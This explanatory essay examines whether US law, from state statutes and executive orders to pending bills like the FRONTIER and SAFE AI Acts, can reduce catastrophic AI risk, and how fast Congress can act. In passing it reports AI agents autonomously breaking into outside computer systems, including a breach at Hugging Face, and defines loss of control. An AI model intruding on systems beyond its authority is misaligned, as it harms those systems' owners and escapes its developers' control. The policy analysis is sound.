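# Whether Legislators and Regulators Can Write Rules That Reliably Make Advanced AI Safe

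## What does it mean for a rule to make advanced AI safe?

AI safety regulation is the use of law and official pressure to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In the United States, it so far consists of a few state laws, some presidential orders and promises that the largest AI companies have made to the White House. The dispute over whether Congress should add a national law is partly about how dangerous the technology is and partly about what government can do. Some people who take the dangers seriously doubt that legislators and agencies can write rules that would reduce them, while others answer that clumsy rules are better than none. To judge between these views, we first need to know what the rules would govern and what would count as success.

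### Frontier models and their dangers

The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Legal rules need a more precise test than "most capable", which could be based on the computation used in training or on what a model can do. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023, used a compute threshold, setting reporting duties for models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under an order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Developers can calculate for themselves whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but they have to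 ask the government whether it is covered by the June order.

People can misuse a frontier model, for example by having it break into a hospital's network. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. Ordinary law already covers some misuse, and the June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. When a model breaks in by itself, there may be no such person to prosecute. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse OpenAI. A rule against loss of control therefore has to apply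 to the developer, and mostly before an incident happens. It may also need quite different requirements from a rule against misuse. For example, protecting a model from theft helps considerably to prevent misuse, but does very little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

In this debate, "safe" usually means that catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, is low. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Biased hiring software and chatbots that give bad advice raise separate legal questions, and a law could deal with those well without reducing catastrophic risk.

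### Four legal instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and a president or governor usually signs. It can compel private companies, set penalties and create agencies. It lasts until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires under its own terms. A federal statute can also displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption.

Agency regulations fill in what a statute leaves general. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final text, a procedure called rulemaking. A regulation binds companies much as a statute does, but only within the power that the legislature granted. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Illinois AI safety law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to spell out what those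 are. The companies pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete over who can cause the least trouble. The draft federal bill reviewed in that essay would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licenses. A later administration can undo a regulation, though it generally has to go through rulemaking again.

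An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies that can take effect at once. It cannot give an agency powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) presents Trump's own June order as a measure for innovation and cybersecurity. The order invites developers to show the government their models before release, but according to Lennett, its text expressly states that it does not authorize any mandatory license. Executive power over AI can still be very strong where an older statute applies. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls, which rest on older statutes,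 to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

A voluntary commitment has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to help run the federal committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, reads the pact as a government lawyer would. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and establish standards. By law, Martin's old committee could accept only agreements that were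 effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin finds that others would have to supply all four qualities for this pact.

Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was kinder in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the pact in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The pact has since become more specific. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December 6 the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Moving from a vague pledge to a dated one in ten weeks is fast by the standards of lawmaking, but a company can still drop the promise without breaking any AI safety statute.

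### What the rules demand

Any of these instruments can carry any of the main kinds of safety rule, though only a binding one can force a company to comply:

- Publication of safety frameworks: the developer publishes an account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models.
- Incident reporting: the developer tells the government, within a set time, about specified dangerous events, such as the theft of a model.
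- Audits: an outside body checks whether the developer's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows its own framework. Some bills would license such bodies as "independent verification organizations".
- Licensing before release: the developer obtains approval before it puts a model into use.
- Emergency stop powers: an official can order the developer to halt work on a model or shut it down.
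- Limits on the pace of development: the developer keeps the growth of its models' capabilities, or of the resources that go into them, within set bounds.

Publication, reporting and audits mainly produce information. Licensing, stop powers and pace limits let the government block a model or slow development, but an official first has to judge that the particular model or pace is too dangerous.

As of December 2026, the binding American rules written specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models are state laws. California's has been in force since January, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. All three rely on publication and reporting, and Illinois's adds audits. No comprehensive federal statute exists, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills, which together include licensing, emergency halting orders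 and limits on pace.

### Reliable safety and lower risk

People often confuse two claims about such rules. The first is that rules can reliably make advanced AI safe, meaning that if developers comply and agencies do their work, the catastrophic risk falls to a level people could reasonably accept. The second is that rules can make the risk lower than it would be without them.

Some invented figures show the difference between making AI safer and making it safe. If frontier AI carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over ten years would be about 18 per cent. A law that halved the yearly risk would bring the ten-year figure to just under 10 per cent. That law would be one of the most valuable any legislature had passed, but the remaining risk would still be too high to call AI safe.

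Much of the evidence that critics of regulation cite counts only against the claim that rules are reliable. When an audit misses a flaw or an agency takes three years to finish a regulation, that shows no one should depend on the rule alone, but the rule may still have reduced the risk. To refute the more modest claim that a rule reduces risk, a critic has to show that it made no difference or that it did more harm than good, perhaps by displacing something better. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by treating proof that a reporting law uncovered some dangerous incidents as proof that reporting is enough. If a severe loss of control allowed no second attempt, a rule that merely helped might leave most of the problem unsolved.

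The most general sceptical argument is that governments have the wrong incentives to make AI safe. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, compares a politician with a retiring farmer. The farmer will not exhaust the soil in the last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician near the end of a final term owns nothing comparable. Tabarrok grants that companies' incentives are badly flawed in important ways, and asks whether anyone can rely on government to improve them. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo went further and argued against even the modest claim. He said that rules strong enough to satisfy the greatest pessimists might themselves cause disaster, through tyranny or because governments would handle the technical work worse than companies. The farm comparison is weaker than it looks, because a farm's price reflects damage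 to the farm, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, conceded much of Tabarrok's premise, writing that "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because the outlook without it is worse. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die untreated, and asked for specific rules, starting with public reports on what companies' internal systems can do, rather than more regulation of every sort. Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. Serious intervention may then be necessary, and only the federal government could carry it out, but it cannot build the expertise in days or months. Bullock therefore thinks it should start now, even with imperfect laws. Bullock holds that a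 flawed federal auditing provision is at least marginally better than none, but opposed the draft bill that contained one because it would also have overridden state laws.

### Five parts of competence

People who call Congress or an agency incompetent to regulate AI may mean any of several failings, and a government can have one of them without the others.

Legislators must be willing to regulate AI before their skill at it matters, and a refusal to act does not show that they would act badly. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies that "they can self-police", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support. The public is much keener on regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 per cent of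 Americans wanted safety guardrails.

Lawmakers may lack knowledge that specialists have, which expert staff and hearings can provide. On other questions, such as how to prove that a model will not act against its instructions, the specialists themselves may have no settled answer. Better staff will not provide one, though they may stop a legislature from writing a rule that assumes the answer is known.

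Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. A law takes time to make, and then it stays the same while the technology keeps changing. Duball reports that Johnson said the proposals in a House task force's December 2024 report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he also blamed "elusive" consensus and was arguing against new regulation at the time. The SAFE AI Act is a firmer example. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Delay harms some rules more than others. A duty to publish whatever safety tests a company currently runs can stay relevant for longer than a fixed number in a statute, which becomes outdated.

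Execution means hiring people, writing regulations, inspecting and enforcing after a law passes. A company can follow a rule exactly and still tell the public little. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework in general terms.

The last part is the ability to correct mistakes, which matters more the less anyone knows at the start. The draft bill that Bullock criticized has since become the FRONTIER Act, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Revision can also weaken a rule. In May 2026 Trump shelved a first draft of the June order after an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, and Lennett notes that the final text cut this to 30. Both changes came before anything took effect, when revision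 is easy. To amend a statute, supporters have to get a second bill through the same Congress that struggled to pass the first.

The action against Fable 5 shows that a government can have some of these abilities without the others. The administration had the will to act and moved within days. Bullock faults nearly everything else: the government was apparently caught by surprise, it used powers designed for other purposes, and the company had no due process. A carefully drafted statute would also fail if it arrived after the models it described had gone out of use.

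## Can Congress pass an AI safety law in time?

An AI safety law has to pass both chambers of Congress and, in nearly every case, be signed by the president. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to plan AI legislation. Congress has added no guardrails to AI development since, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

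Members of the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, introduced well over a hundred AI bills. Members of the current one have introduced dozens, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Neither Congress has enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. That record is less damning because almost all bills fail. The previous Congress saw more than 15,000 bills introduced on all subjects, and fewer than 300 became law.

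### From draft to signature

Any member can introduce a bill, so nobody can stop one at the drafting stage, but sponsors can use that stage to find out who will oppose them later. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments from experts and the public before formally introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

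An introduced bill goes to a committee. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chair can kill a bill by never scheduling it, but may lack the votes to advance one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has been working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill and that Cruz said he was frustrated. Without agreement between the parties, any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

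Bills that clear committee then compete for floor time, which the Speaker largely controls in the House. In September, Broadband Breakfast (2026) ran the headline *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*. By then Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed.

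House members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign it. Petitions rarely succeed, but a successful one can work fast. In November 2025, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used one to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which Speaker Mike Johnson had resisted for months. The House passed the bill 427 to 1, and it became law a week after the petition got its last signature.

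In the Senate, debate on most bills ends only when 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so 41 can block a bill by refusing. Even with 60 votes, the procedure can take several days, which gives the majority leader a reason to avoid any bill that a few senators would delay. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call and other reporters that he did not expect an AI measure to get a vote, citing the tight calendar and other priorities.

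Both chambers must then pass identical text. No frontier AI bill has got that far, but the chambers are likely to disagree over which department should handle AI safety. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would give the job to the Commerce Department. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Negotiators would have to pick one or divide the work, and either chamber could reject the result.

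Finally, the president can veto the bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. About two weeks later, he signed the White House commitment with the AI companies, which says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. He would therefore probably veto some bills, but not necessarily all of them.

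### Unanimous consent and must-pass bills

Senators can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent. One senator asks the chamber to pass a bill at once, and it passes if nobody objects. The Senate handles a lot of routine business this way. A single objection blocks the request, but the bill can still go through the ordinary steps.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, put forward the AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy had earlier called passing an AI bill "impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought this modest bill was the only one that could pass soon.

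Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his argument that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and that doctors might have to put a kill switch into programs that check prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The next day Paul told reporters that settling the rules for a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". Paul was right at least about the method. Passing a bill by unanimous consent leaves little room for debate or amendment, whereas a committee markup can catch mistakes such as a definition that covers prescription software.

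On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar request for a more ambitious bill that did not yet have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible".

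Cruz objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz, the chair, whose own AI bill had stalled, also said that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and that Congress must not legislate on AI hastily.

The Senate never voted on these bills, so neither episode shows that most senators opposed them. Requests like these are unlikely to succeed, and senators often make them to get the other side's reasons on the record.

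The other shortcut is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization or a bill to keep the government open. A measure that might never get floor time by itself can pass this way, because opponents have to reject the whole package or persuade the negotiators to take it out. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto.

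People who want less AI regulation have used the same route. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill. Budget rules let the Senate pass such a bill with a simple majority, so the moratorium did not need 60 votes. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add similar language to the defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out that December.

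A safety law would be hard to pass through budget reconciliation, because senators can challenge any provision that has little to do with spending or revenue. The defense bill is a better fit, especially for rules about cyberattacks and model theft. But a few leaders and committee chairs settle that bill's final text, largely in private, so the safety law's sponsors would depend on them.

### Seven weeks to a bill, then a long wait

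The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Before the draft was out, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft turned the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also rejected preemption.

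Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors had also changed how the bill determines which companies it covers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said coverage now depended on how much a company invests in AI research and development.

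Seven weeks is quick for a bill this technical, and it shows that a small bipartisan group can draft, listen and redraft at a decent pace. Progress was much slower after that. In mid-September Roll Call reported that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and certain Democrats, although the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's efforts on AI. Trahan's later revision, which leaves stronger state laws in place, addresses Carson's complaint but could lose Republican votes, since Cruz wants a federal law precisely to deal with the states.

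The number of competing AI proposals has grown. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in the Senate alone, from Kennedy, Hawley and Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote. The outline of the SAFE AI Act followed on November 19 as a stronger rival to the FRONTIER Act. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass in the lame-duck session will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the committee work starts again.

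### How fast Congress can move

Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* began with the sentence "Congress has a long history of failing to regulate technology" and expected AI to go the same way. The history is real, but it does not prove that Congress cannot act quickly.

On September 20, 2008, during the banking crisis, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for authority to spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. The Senate put the rescue into an unrelated bill on mental-health insurance and passed it on October 1. The House passed it two days later, with 58 more votes in favor than the first time, and President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the Treasury's request.

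The CARES Act, the main economic relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, was faster still. Senate Republicans introduced their version on March 19, 2020, and the Senate passed a bill worth about $2.2 trillion by 96–0 on March 25. Massie tried to force a recorded vote in the House, but leaders had brought enough members back to Washington to keep him from delaying the bill. Trump signed it on March 27.

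These laws show that the steps in the process can take only days when enough people want the same thing. They are weaker evidence about AI rules because both mostly distributed money through existing departments. Writing new duties for banks took far longer. The Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation after the same crisis, became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

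Congress can sometimes regulate quickly after a crisis too. It created the Transportation Security Administration to screen air passengers within ten weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Solender cites that law as one of several examples of how the parties now tend to cooperate after crises.

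Congress has passed one AI-related restriction without a national emergency. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them on request. Its sponsors first introduced it in June 2024, and Trump signed it in May 2025 after the Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. The lead sponsors in the Senate were Cruz and Klobuchar, whose talks on catastrophic risk stalled in 2026. They could agree on a law against a harm that was widely understood and hard to defend. Catastrophic risk is much more contested, and a law to reduce it would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the country.

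The incidents of 2026 partly tested whether crises move Congress. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears, members of both parties started new initiatives within a week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and demanded a vote, but they did not get one before the recess. Most voters had felt nothing comparable to a falling stock market or a closed school. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic event occurred before the election. A law passed in response to such an event would come too late to prevent it, though it could help against the next one.

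### Ability, willingness or disagreement

People give three explanations for the lack of a law, and each has different implications. If Congress is unable to act, a new majority will fail as well. If its leaders are unwilling, replacing them could be enough. If members want different laws, passing one will require a compromise, whoever is in charge.

Some political leaders appear unwilling to regulate AI. Johnson said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act. Although the warnings were then at their height, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their September 15 policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes "political intransigence in Washington".

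Massie thinks the reason is money. In Newsweek's account, he says technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, and concludes: "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Industry money may well weaken or delay a bill, but the companies are not all asking for the same thing. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks. Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and safety groups, who feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Massie could reply that each company is lobbying for the law it would find easiest to live with.

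Disagreement explains more of what happened in the Senate. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties, although Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation. The bills differ on basic matters such as who would be in charge. Warner's creates a new board, Hawley's relies on the Energy Department and Kennedy's leaves the switch with the companies. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes both a light-touch law and replacing state laws with a weak federal standard, which rules out much of what Cruz wants.

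Warner told the Senate that no member he had spoken to, in either party, doubted the need to act. Even if that is true, it does not mean any one bill has 60 votes. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) likewise describes a broader willingness to regulate but perhaps no quick path to a law.

The argument that Congress lacks the ability to act in time is the weakest of the three, because Congress has passed other laws quickly. The legislative process still matters because it determines how much agreement a law needs. A 55 to 45 majority could pass a law in many legislatures but is normally too small to do so in the US Senate. Congress is therefore slow mainly on subjects that divide it, and a sceptic who expects AI to keep dividing Congress has good reason not to rely on a timely law.

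My reading of the evidence would be different for each chamber, and so would the remedy.

In the House, a simple majority is enough to pass a bill, but the Speaker chose not to hold a vote. In the Senate, the majority leader and the Commerce chair were trying to write a bill but could not get agreement on it.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). From January they will choose the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and every committee chair, so a bill will no longer fail because Johnson declines to schedule it or Cruz declines to mark it up.

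The 60-vote hurdle and the veto will remain. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Democrats would then need four Republicans to end debate, which is plausible because two, Hawley and Kennedy, have already backed AI safety bills. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but they would still need those eleven if Trump vetoed the bill.

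They also disagree about how to organize the work. AI safety is now split among several committees, including those that handle commerce, energy and homeland security. In his letter, Hickenlooper says the Senate is "acting too slowly" and proposes a select committee (a special panel for one subject) with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had made a similar call in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu has privately pitched the idea for the House.

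Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, prefers a joint committee of both chambers. His plan would also move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate and strengthen oversight by current committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint panel modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills directly to the House and Senate floors. Joint committees normally lack that power.

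A panel that can only hold hearings would build knowledge, but Congress could also use it as a reason to wait, which was Kennedy's objection to Paul's proposal. If the panel could write bills, it would take jurisdiction from existing committee chairs, who would have reason to resist. Van Hollen's plan would avoid most of the delay by having Congress pass bills while the new committee gets started. In the House, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus has no formal power over bills, but it can help find votes for them.

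Even if Congress were willing to pass an AI safety law, the law might take effect too late. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the end of June 2027, which would be fast for a contested law not prompted by a disaster, most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months later, at the end of 2028. By then, the two years in which Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security would be over.

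## Do lawmakers understand AI well enough to draft the rules?

A law that passes in time can still fail if the people who wrote it misunderstood what they were regulating. Hearings are a poor test of what lawmakers know, because members use their few minutes partly to get statements on the record. In April 2018, Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive if its users didn't pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." People who think Congress is out of its depth like to cite this exchange, but Hatch had worked on technology policy for years and may well have known the answer. Bills are better evidence, and people other than the members write most of their text.

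### Where the knowledge comes from

A few members of Congress know the subject firsthand. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and in his seventies Don Beyer began studying machine learning at a university. Obernolte and Lieu led the House task force whose December 2024 report made 89 recommendations on AI.

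Most members depend on their staff. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who also answer letters and run the offices back home, so whoever handles AI usually handles several other subjects too. Committee staff are more specialized, but a new Republican majority cut their number in the House from about 2,100 in 1993 to about 1,250 in 1995, and it never recovered.

Congress's research bodies have shrunk as well. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions in confidence and writes background reports, has about 600 employees, down from more than 800 in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which mainly audits federal programs, shrank from over 5,000 employees in the early 1990s to about 3,300 by the end of that decade, and has regained only a little of the loss. The nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn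 members' ideas into statutory language, but they rely on others to explain the technology.

Fellowships provide some of the missing expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded the TechCongress fellowship in the 2010s after finding, he said, only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI specialists in congressional offices. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about catastrophic AI risk. Critics complained that the fellows would steer Congress towards that worry. An office that cannot afford its own expert has to accept one paid by an outside funder, whose priorities may influence the expert's advice.

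These figures matter less for drafting than they seem to, because a dozen well-informed people can write a good bill. The shortage of well-informed members is a bigger problem when the other 500 or so have to decide whether to believe the drafters.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an agency to help it understand technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees requested studies, and the staff worked with panels of outside experts to set out the evidence and the policy options, usually without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

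The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised to cut government and wanted to start with their own branch. OTA cost about $22 million a year and had roughly 140 permanent staff. Its critics said it duplicated other agencies' work and its reports came too late to help with legislation. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on President Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defense. Congress ended its funding, and the office closed that September. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it.

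In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration for advice, and that year the academy recommended strengthening Congress's existing research bodies instead. The Government Accountability Office had just set up a science and technology team with 49 people, which grew to more than 100 within a few years. The team writes long assessments, some of them on AI, and two-page explainers for members with little time.

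Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would not have solved the problem by itself, because the office's full assessments often took well over a year, and a report on AI can be out of date by then. Congress would gain more from permanent specialists who could read a draft bill in a week and tell members of either party what was wrong with it.

### What officials know and believe

Few surveys have tested what federal lawmakers know about AI. The closest evidence is about their staff's general expertise. In 2017 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, surveyed 184 senior staff. Only 15 per cent were very satisfied with the knowledge and skills of staff in their chamber, and 24 per cent were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress. The survey is old, and it measured satisfaction, which may fall as people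 learn what expertise they lack.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, reports on surveys of several hundred local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most still favored government oversight, and support among Republicans grew from a minority to a majority between the two surveys. Local officials do not write frontier AI laws, but many state and federal legislators start out as local officials.

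In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy and recorded who clicked on the links. Emails that told a story attracted about as much interest as emails that contained expert information, and both attracted more than a plain message. Clicks show only attention, but attention determines which subjects a busy office studies.

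### Lobbying as free labor

Lobbyists supply much of the expertise that Congress does not pay for. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds, as people usually imagine. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time and staff. A lobbyist provides research, draft text and political intelligence on one of those issues, so the legislator gets more done on it without changing their opinions.

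Suppose an office has ten weeks of staff time and gives four to AI and six to health care. If a group supplies five weeks of useful work on AI, the office can do nine weeks' worth without taking time from health care. Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant, because the office still has to do some of its own work to use it. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to buy votes.

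According to the theory, legislators' ignorance about AI is less of a problem because those who want to regulate it can get competent help for free. But this help can skew whose bills get written, since groups with money can make their allies more productive, while members whose views have no wealthy backers have to do the work themselves.

Lobbyists are one source of help for lawmakers, and lobbying on AI has grown quickly. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Over the same three years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on AI and many other subjects.

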